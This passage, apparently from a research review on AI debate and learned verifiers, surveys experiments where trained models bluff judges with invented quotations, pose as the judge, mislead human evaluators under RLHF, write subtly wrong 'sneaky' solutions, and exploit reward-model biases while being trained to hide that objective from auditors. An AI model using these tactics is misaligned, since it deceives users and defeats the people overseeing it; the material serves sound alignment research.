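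When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic behaved worse. It routinely bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, with bold type and capitals for emphasis. When the solver could write a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed closer to the truth than with a critique alone. The solver's accuracy also improved, nearly matching what a critique alone had achieved with the normal judge. But the rebuttals used the same typographic emphasis and made accusations against the critic, so both roles were learning rhetoric that Kenton and colleagues say they had not hoped for.

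No person judged any of these outputs, so the last column of this table is an inference from the kind of behavior involved.

| Learned behavior | Who learned it | Likely effect on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | Single speaker | Probably persuasive |
| Invented quotations and false accusations of misreading | Critic before the weakened judge | Persuasive to a reader who does not check the original |
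| Calling a problem flawed, or quibbling over its wording | Single speaker and critic | Persuasive to a reader who does not know the subject |
| Bold type, capitals and accusations | Critic, and solver in rebuttals | Uncertain, since it may also annoy |
| Very long critiques | Critic without a word limit | Uncertain, since a reader may give up or be impressed |
| Text posing as the judge | Single speaker | Probably little |

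The first row has the best support, because crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive texts. Text posing as the judge looks like an exploit specific to the model judge. A language model receives its instructions and the solution as one stream of text, so a passage that resembles a favorable verdict may make it more likely to write one. A human judge who reads "The judge is convinced" knows whether that is true, though it could still sway them a little, as a report that others have approved often does.

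To restrain the critic, Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for exceeding the limit. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy held steady. The limits also prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. They think that players trained in debate without restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

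They also found that these habits carried over easily to new problems. With a fifth of the training data, the system rewarded by the answer-checking program did much worse on held-out problems than on training problems. The gap was smaller for the system rewarded by the judge. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If that is right, a speaker trained on one subject would keep its authoritative tone on others.

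Two smaller experiments bear on human ratings. In the first, the judge saw two solutions side by side and picked the better one, as people usually do when they rate answers for a reward model. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that read a single solution, because the pairwise judge picked on grounds other than correctness. In the second, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct verdicts in training. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Perhaps the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

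### Accurate solvers and misleading critics

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a less encouraging result. Researchers trained an open Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, as the weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose above the level reached with single-speaker training. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer format, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Here too, language models gave all the verdicts. The researchers suggest that developers might fine-tune such a judge to match people's judgments of debates, which would turn it into a human model.

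The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the solver's incentive depends on the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a critic that attacks everything lowers these figures to 30% and 10%. If half the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. The judge still accepts right solutions 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 40, so the solver still gains by being right.

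A developer who only needs the solver's answer might accept this. But in Kenton and colleagues' design the critic and the solver are the same network, so any skill at bluffing stays in that network after training, and measuring the accuracy of its solutions would not reveal it.

Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments differ because the other group's problems were too easy for its starting model, which led the group to shorten the model's reasoning. The other group blames its debate rules, which gave the critic the last word and never rewarded it for agreeing. Kenton and colleagues' critic also earned nothing by agreeing, and it spoke last when there was no rebuttal. The word limit and the stronger judge may therefore each account for part of the difference, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

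The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same game without training any models. It used 28 problems covering programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judges were general-purpose open models with no training on human verdicts about debates, and they scored each exchange with a single token. The researchers then computed which solution would win if each player submitted the best of several attempts.

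When the solver alone picked its best attempt for the judge, it reward hacked on programming, where its win rate rose but its accuracy fell. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally made the solver more accurate, and a rebuttal helped further on programming and the grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Letting the critic pick its best critique instead of submitting a random one made no detectable difference.

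Arcadia Alignment's results therefore suggest that a prompted critic is nearly as good as an optimized one. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than single-speaker training, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

Both could be right, since selection can change a model's answers much less than training can. Picking the best of $n$ answers makes any particular answer at most $n$ times more likely. Best-of-10 selection can therefore raise the frequency of a trick from one answer in 10,000 to at most one in 1,000, whereas training can make it universal, as the single speaker's fake verdicts nearly were. A frozen critic may handle the mistakes a model already makes but fail against tricks that develop later. Arcadia Alignment lists this kind of universal judge-hacking among the effects its method can't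 study, and adds that its sample was too small to detect modest benefits from a better critic.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when a critic helps. The proposer produces its own answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The experiments used five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as judge. The debaters were not trained against the judges, and tests or answer keys determined which answers were correct.

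Adding a critic improved the judge's labeling of answers in three of five pairs, by 14 to 16 points on a score that averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers. With a simpler prompt, one pair's gain was 7 points. The critic had no effect in the other two pairs. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's view as testimony.

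The benefit came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the pairs that improved, the judge endorsed a wrong answer 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers barely more often. In the transit example, lowering the pass rate of bad designs from 20% to 12% would raise the chance that a passing design is good from 82% to 88%. Rebuttals gave no measurable further benefit.

The two conditions are only a hypothesis, since there are just five pairs. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a rewritten account that adds a mathematics setting, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. This seems to conflict with the result from Kenton and colleagues, whose weakened judge gained most from an extra round. The weakened judge may still have been above the threshold, or rebuttals may help mainly by changing what debaters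 learn in training, which an experiment without training can't detect.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* that selection can also favor deception. They evolved written instructions for debaters instead of adjusting a network's weights, starting with 35 strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the debaters argued over questions about short stories that the judge, another language model, could not read. The researchers then dropped the weaker half of the strategies in each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest.

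In one run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. In another run, strategies that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89. A judge can therefore reward good arguments overall and still favor deception once the competition gets strong, though the two-generation lead in a single run may be chance. Unlike a trained network's learned behavior, these strategies are written in plain language, so researchers could read the winning ones or give them to human debaters.

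### A judge trained on human verdicts

Only one of these experiments used a judge trained on human ratings. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on 1,611 transcripts from two earlier projects, 851 of debates and 760 of single consultants. Each transcript was labeled with a human judge's verdict on which side was right and that judge's confidence, from 50% to 100%. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that the verdict may be wrong in about 10% of cases.

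The judge was fine-tuned because the original model's stated probabilities were overconfident and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants argued the correct side only half the time. Training on people's verdicts made it more accurate and better calibrated.

The debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They argued about multiple-choice questions on short stories, which they could read in full but the judge could see only through quotations. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches. The judge scored the debates that followed from each, and training made the debater more likely to give the speech that raised the judge's confidence. Consultants trained in much the same way, but without an opponent.

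Training raised the debaters' estimated win rate against an average opponent from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training also raised how often consultants won the judge's approval, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

These figures allow an estimate of how much better the consultants became at defending falsehoods. The judge's accuracy with consultants averaged 68% across training and showed no trend. Half the consultants argued for the truth, so at 68% accuracy the judge must accept true claims 36 points more often than false ones. At a 36% approval rate, the judge accepts about 54% of true claims and 18% of false ones. At 50% approval, it accepts 68% and 32%. Acceptance of both true and false claims therefore rose by about 14 points. This judge had learned from human verdicts, but nobody showed the trained consultants' speeches to people,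 so the estimate applies only to the judge.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much text from the stories as before. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech was repeated from the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside an opponent's evidence.

There was little sign that debaters' replies to each other made the judge more accurate. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches. One-round debates, which allowed no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates. This weakens the hope that an opponent limits persuasion by exposing tricks. In this experiment, most of the protection seems to have come from showing the judge both sides'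 evidence.

Arnesen and colleagues then asked whether the trained models had learned to persuade only the judge they trained against. They had GPT-4o, with no extra training on debates, judge debaters and consultants from different stages of training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They conclude that debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned features that appeal to one particular judge.

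The correlation may be lower for consultants partly because their win rates spanned only 14 points over training, compared with 36 for debaters. The same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrower. If the noise was the same for both judges, and for debaters and consultants, the narrower range would lower the correlation from 0.98 to about 0.88. That leaves most of the drop to 0.51 unexplained, although the noise probably differed between debaters and consultants, because debaters' win rates came from a tournament with many matches per model.

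The larger problem is that neither judge is a person. Two judges' scores can correlate at 0.98 with each other while their correlation with human verdicts is high, zero or negative. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also come from the same developer, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested agreed with one another much more than with people. A habit that earns high scores from both judges could work on language models in general without working on people. The first judge was fine-tuned on human verdicts, but GPT-4o was not fine-tuned and ranked the debaters almost identically, so the debaters' gains may owe little to what the first judge learned from those verdicts.

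The strongest reason to expect the result to transfer to people is that the debaters learned to quote the story, which gives any reader, human or not, more evidence. Quoting would help people find the truth as long as the quotations are fair, but it would mislead them if debaters learned to quote selectively. The 4-point gain in accuracy suggests that the quotations helped the model judge on balance.

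### A model taught its verifier's biases

A trained speaker may have learned habits that happened to score well, or it may have an explicit model of what its verifier rewards and apply it to new situations. Text written as if by the judge doesn't show which is true, because Kenton and colleagues' prompt told the solver that a judge would evaluate its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built a model with an explicit picture of this kind for an auditing exercise, in which four teams of people investigated the model without being told its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the construction with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend movies or that give a country's population in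 parentheses. They then produced pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one in each pair that exploited more of the biases. A language-model classifier counted the exploited biases, so neither people nor a reward model trained on human ratings scored the answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of this second stage, so the model had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. After training, it exploited these five more often too. Learning only rewarded habits would not explain this increase, so the model must have connected the documents' descriptions with the aim of scoring well.

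They also found a pattern in the network's internal activity, first identified in the original Llama model, that appeared both when the model exploited biases and when it processed documents about them. The same pattern responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it is not a reliable sign of the objective. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, without showing it low-scoring ones, generalized less well to the five biases.

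This is good evidence that a policy can have explicit knowledge of its verifier and act on it, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such knowledge. The model learned about its verifier from documents written for that purpose rather than from scores. A debater trained only on a judge's verdicts would have to infer the judge's preferences or already know about them from pretraining.

The biases in this case also did not match human preferences. The model wrote as much in one answer, and few readers want a movie recommendation at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis. A model trained on accurate descriptions of how raters misjudge arguments could use the same ability on people. Nobody would need to write those descriptions, because ordinary pretraining text already contains a great deal about persuasion.

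In a final stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to hide its objective. Before this, an automated questioner could get it to describe the biases and say that it was exploiting them. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner had a list of the biases or wrote the opening words of the model's reply. It still exploited the biases at the same rate. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a debater whether it has an explicit picture of its judge.

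## Do skills learned against a machine judge work on people

Kenton et al. and Arnesen et al. tested their trained debaters only on language models. Other researchers have measured how people respond to systems that were trained against a machine judge or whose replies a machine judge picked. Their studies differ in where the judge's standard came from and in whether the system faced an opponent.

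### A speaker trained on people's verdicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters using the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a verifier learns from human ratings and a system then trains against it. People checked the models' answers from before and after this training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs. Both tasks come with answer keys, so the researchers knew when people's verdicts were wrong.

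The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One learned from 8,525 evaluations by people who had no time limit. Each evaluation covered an answer and an argument for it, written by a person or by GPT-4. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the answer key. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

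In the human test, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer to a question was right, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

| What the reward was built from | Rise in people's approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
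|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests per program | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

If accuracy didn't change, the first two columns of figures are enough to work out which extra answers people accepted. Approval rises when people accept more answers, right or wrong, while errors rise when they accept more wrong answers or fewer right ones. The rise in wrong answers accepted is therefore half the sum of the two increases, and the rise in right answers accepted is half of what remains after subtracting the increase in errors from the increase in approval. On this estimate, out of every 100 answers,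 people accepted about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones after training on evaluations of arguments, 8 more wrong and 1 more right after training on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and 14 more wrong and no more right after training on the simple tests. Nearly all the improvement a developer would have seen in the approval rate came from people accepting mistakes.

After the model was trained on evaluations of arguments, people judging its answers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Part of this comes from the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted unsure evaluators as rejecting the answer. On the log-odds scale of the confidence example, training raised people's approval of wrong answers by about one point in both versions of the reading task and about 0.8 points in programming. These increases are close to the one point that a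 confident tone added in that example's invented figures.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% of evaluators after the model was trained on evaluations of arguments, 76% after it was trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons and 90% after it was trained on the simple tests. People did not try less hard with the trained model, since readers used the full three minutes with both models and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

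### How the trained speakers misled people

Both the trained and the untrained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic effect of free access to research papers, and an evaluator agreed because the statistics supported the answer. The trained model also picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer and stuck to one line of argument. The untrained model sometimes switched partway through from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

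The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the students thought of, usually three to five. In one example, its program passed all of the students' tests but 26.8% of the tests in the answer key. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the answer key's tests but failed the first test the students tried. The students wrote their tests after training ended, so the model could not have seen them. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed the students to rely on tests.

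The programming result matters most for proposals to replace the human judge with code, because the judge in that case was code. It contained no neural network and had not learned from human ratings, so it was not a human model in the sense used here. But its builders had copied the way people check programs, including what people fail to check. Wrong programs that pass two simple tests also tend to pass a student's simple tests, which is all the covariance condition requires. An exact checker therefore protects people only if it also catches the mistakes they would miss.

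In a control that supports this interpretation, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the full answer key and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the other rewards. An answer key gives every wrong answer the same score, so a wrong answer that people accept scores no higher than one they reject. In the reading task, however, the key scored only the model's choice and not its argument, so nothing pushed the model to argue well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

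They also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe of the network's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained in the ordinary way.

The study's most obvious weakness is its three-minute time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read in that time, so evaluators had to search the passage for support or trust the argument. People with an hour might have caught many of the errors, although Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from people who spend about a minute.

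A second weakness is that the models may not have been given the passage in training. An appendix lists the question-answering model's input as the question and the answer options, and the reward model's input as those plus the answer and its argument. It doesn't mention the passage. Some of the question-answering model's arguments quote the passage, so that model may have seen at least part of it. But a reward model without the passage could not have checked an argument against it, and could only have scored how plausible the argument sounded. Training would then have favored persuasive arguments more than usual, though a debate judge who sees only the debaters' quotations is in a similar position.

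The models were also small, and a stronger model might have earned more of its reward by answering correctly. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where ten people did all the judging ($p = 0.049$).

### A verifier trained without raters

An answer key covers only some questions, so a developer could train a verifier to predict what the key would have shown for the others. Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers on outcome labels and tested how training a model against them affects people's judgment of its answers.

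The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier was trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss that reward models use, on pairs of solutions to the same problem, to score the right solution higher than the wrong one. The main difference from a reward model was that an answer key, rather than a person, determined which solution was better. In the runs later tested on people, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the model that wrote the solutions.

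The larger model, called the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly and that were correct when it played the helpful role, or wrong when it played the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles, then retrained the prover from its starting point.

Some early sneaky solutions scored well although they made no sense. In one problem, Alex sells 60% of his 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task is to find how many are left. The solution included speculation that Alex's relatives might have pressured him into selling lemonade, and it never reached the answer, 48. This exploit is specific to the machine judge, since no attentive person would accept the solution.

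One sneaky solution from a later round answered a problem about two people splitting the cost of painting three rooms. It correctly added the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but when it divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, it got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore called for four gallons instead of three and put each person's share at $100 instead of $75. Every other step was sound. GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece and found the same trend, in which the typical piece became more valid over the rounds while the worst piece stayed bad.

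This progression suggests how a prover can get better at persuading people without any human raters. Each new verifier learns to reject the nonsense that fooled the last one, so the prover has to find wrong solutions that are harder to detect. The remaining ones contain a small slip in otherwise good reasoning, which a hurried person also tends to miss. Improving the verifier would then remove the exploits that work only on the verifier and leave the errors that also fool people.

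The evidence that these skills work on people is thin. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute to judge each solution. They judged most sneaky solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results, because people saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have raised accuracy, so it can't explain the decline. Fatigue could, but the same people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds on solutions from a prover that had no assigned role and trained only to raise the verifier's score. This is weak evidence against fatigue, and ten people are too few to rule it out.

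The evidence about the helpful role is much better. In the main study, 75 people gave 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution, and became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training and were correct far more often.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on the answer key alone. It became the most accurate of all, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Removing the learned verifier therefore removed both the pressure to persuade and the pressure to be understandable. In the control by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, people became better calibrated about programs from a model trained on the full answer key. Differences in training length and type of problem may explain why the results differed.

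If the pilot result is right, removing human ratings is not enough to protect people. The covariance condition doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Among wrong answers, the verifier's scores and people's acceptance can rise together because a misplaced decimal in the middle of a good argument is hard for any weak reader to find, whether that reader is a small network or a person with 45 seconds. The verifier may also have picked up human habits from pretraining on human text, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Cleaner pretraining data would help with inherited habits but not with errors that are hard for everyone to find.

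The sneaky prover was told to be wrong and rewarded for it. An ordinary system training alone has no such instructions, so the prover trained only on the verifier's score is a closer match for it. The sneaky prover is more like the dishonest debater, since debate regularly assigns someone to defend the false side. The sneaky prover was also the same network as the helpful prover with a different prompt, so a developer who uses this method to train a model to write solutions that people can check also has a model that can write convincing wrong ones.

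### A verifier that predicts changes of mind

The reward models in these experiments were trained on labels that recorded approval or correctness, so they could favor persuasive answers only as a side effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model to predict persuasion. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far.

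The researchers used the reward model to choose replies and did not train any speaker against it. At each turn, the speaker wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment), and the person received the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, this added 2.32 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

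On commercial models the reward model added much less. It made no difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in the next, for a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. A standard result about selection shows why this matters. Suppose that the predicted and true effects of the candidate replies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and that the true effects have standard deviation $\sigma$. Choosing the reply with the highest prediction out of $n$ then raises the expected effect of that turn by

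$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 replies $m_n$ is about 1.63, and for 20 replies about 1.87. Writing eight more replies therefore raises the gain by only 15%, while halving the spread of the replies halves the gain. If every reply were equally persuasive, even a perfect reward model would add nothing.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, so a speaker trained against the same reward model would probably gain more than the 2.32 points. The researchers also call the figure a likely lower bound, but their reason is that the reward model chose only among replies that used the same persuasion strategy.

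When the reward model chose the open models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points and the number of checkable claims per conversation rose by 1.15. Across the strategies the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of extra persuasion. If that rate applies here, the additional claims explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the reward model must also have chosen more persuasive claims or wording.

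The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it did not become more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy looks like a byproduct of choosing replies for their effect on opinion, using a score that did not penalize false claims.

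A verifier may not need much information about the individual listener. Giving the models information about the person's views and background, in some cases through a reward model trained on it, added only 0.43 points on average. This suggests that ordinary reward models, which predict an average rater, capture most of what is useful for persuading people.

Ordinary commercial training can have a larger effect than this specially built reward model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from the later stages of training. OpenAI has not disclosed those stages, so it's unclear whether a learned verifier was responsible.

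These experiments show that a network trained on people's reported opinions can make a speaker more persuasive to other people. They provide less evidence about a verifier trained to judge answers. There is no reference answer for a political opinion, so a shift in opinion doesn't show that anyone was misled. The labels also measured belief change directly, whereas a debate judge's labels record who seemed to be right.

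### AI against expert persuaders

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters. In a separate experiment on real donations to a charity, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

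The AI persuaders were commercial models prompted to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. Their developers may well have used reward models to train them. But the experiments compared AI with people and did not compare models trained with and without a learned verifier, so they can't show whether a verifier contributed to the AI's advantage.

The length and speed of the AI's replies were a likely source of its advantage. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words at a human pace, its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practiced against it fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

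Some habits that work on a model judge may also work on people. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote almost twice as much text, and Kenton and colleagues' critic won by writing at length until the researchers limited its length. Both habits give the judge more material, and giving people more material also makes AI more persuasive to them. Word limits in a debate may therefore limit how well AI persuades people as well as protect the model judge. This is an inference from political conversations in which nobody argued the other side.

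### Debates judged by people

In two studies, people judged debates that a model judge had helped to shape. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four human biases. Some rewrites moved a claim earlier to anchor the reader's view, and others added length, jargon or logical fallacies. Half the rewrites favored the culprit's accuser and half favored the other side, so an effect on verdicts could be distinguished from an effect on accuracy.

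Six language models judged each rewritten debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewrite only if at least one of the six changed its verdict toward the altered side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated another. The final debates were therefore selected using model judges, though the filter was lenient.

Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The rewrites moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four kinds of rewrite had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

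If people would otherwise have split evenly, 8.6 points correspond to about 0.35 on the log-odds scale, a third of the effect of confidence in the two-debater calculation. That is still larger than the advantage of accusing the real culprit in these debates. People chose the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 52% overall, an advantage of less than 0.1 on the log-odds scale. The stories were deliberately hard, because Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed.

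They attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in all its versions, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four. The gap may exist only because those two stories were easier.

People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have decided against a side first and then found fault with its arguments.

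The study's design limits what we can conclude about transfer from machines to people. Only one side used the device in each debate. Training would push both debaters toward any device that wins, and its effects could then cancel out, as they did in the two-debater calculation. Liu and colleagues also didn't test any rewrites that had failed the screening. If rewrites that left all six models unmoved had moved people just as far, the models' reactions couldn't be used to predict people's. The models followed instructions to use each device, so the study doesn't show whether training would lead debaters to discover it.

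In an earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected arguments for both sides by how well they persuaded a model judge, without using an answer key. They then had people judge the debates, and the people became more accurate. This fits the view that selecting arguments to persuade a model can help human judges when both sides benefit from the selection.

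Kirchner and colleagues note that debaters in this line of work argue about a story mainly with quotations checked against the text. A debater who can't invent quotations has less room to bluff, and the side with the truth usually has more to quote. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that these debaters would be harmless to a person who heard no reply from the other side.

One of the reward models that Wen and colleagues used was trained on human evaluations from the project by Khan and colleagues, and people became worse at judging the speaker trained against it. That speaker had no opponent, could invent evidence, and was produced by reinforcement learning instead of selection. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the outcome.

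None of these studies trained a verifier on people's verdicts on debates, trained debaters against it and then tested those debaters on people. Arnesen and colleagues completed the first two steps but tested the debaters only on model judges. Wen and colleagues completed a version of all three steps, but with a single speaker instead of debaters. We can't assume their result holds for debate, because an opponent changes what a speaker learns. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters developed different habits from their consultants, who argued without an opponent.

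## Ways to take human judgment out of a verifier, and their costs

Developers who want less human judgment in a verifier can change its labels, correct the finished network, change the rules of the debate, or restrict what the debaters know about people.

### Outcome labels and where they run out

Training on outcome labels is the most direct method because the labels don't depend on a rater's opinion. In mathematics and programming, answer keys, software tests and proof checkers supply them with little effort. These labels may not stop models from learning to persuade, since Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers, which trained against verifiers built on such labels, seem to have fooled people as well. A bigger problem is that nobody has outcome labels in the areas where developers most want a verifier.

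*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes one such area, the use of AI agents to do alignment research. Nobody can measure directly whether an AI system is aligned, so researchers measure proxies, such as honesty evaluations, and then judge what the results imply. If they judge too optimistically, a developer may deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error. The outcome label would then arrive too late to train on. Human ratings can't replace the label, because human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks this hard to supervise.

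Questions of value may not have outcome labels, even in principle. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* treats people as by definition the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get from them. It suggests replacing quick preference judgments with expert judgment, deliberation and negotiation, which would still depend on human input.

A developer who has outcome labels for some claims might hope that mixing them with human ratings reduces the influence of raters' opinions. We can test this in the confidence example. Suppose a random share of claims get outcome labels, the others get one rater's approval or rejection, and nothing in the verifier's input indicates which kind of label it is predicting. The verifier's score is the log-odds of a positive label.

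| Share of outcome labels | Predicted approval of a false plain claim | Predicted approval of a false confident claim | Points that confidence adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 38% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 9% | 19% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.75 |

Even when nine labels in ten are outcomes and the rest are ratings, confidence keeps three quarters of its weight in the verifier's log-odds. Only raters approve false claims, and they approve confident ones about twice as often as plain ones, however few of the labels are theirs. A speaker who has to defend a false claim therefore still has nearly the same reason to sound confident. If the developer instead rewards the predicted probability of approval, confidence adds two percentage points, compared with 20 when raters supply every label, so with mixed labels the choice of scale matters more than most of the dilution with outcomes.

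### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the ratings but vary the rationality parameter so that suspect ones count for less. If the language model that serves as their bias detector gives a probability $D_i$ that bias influenced a choice, the parameter for that comparison is
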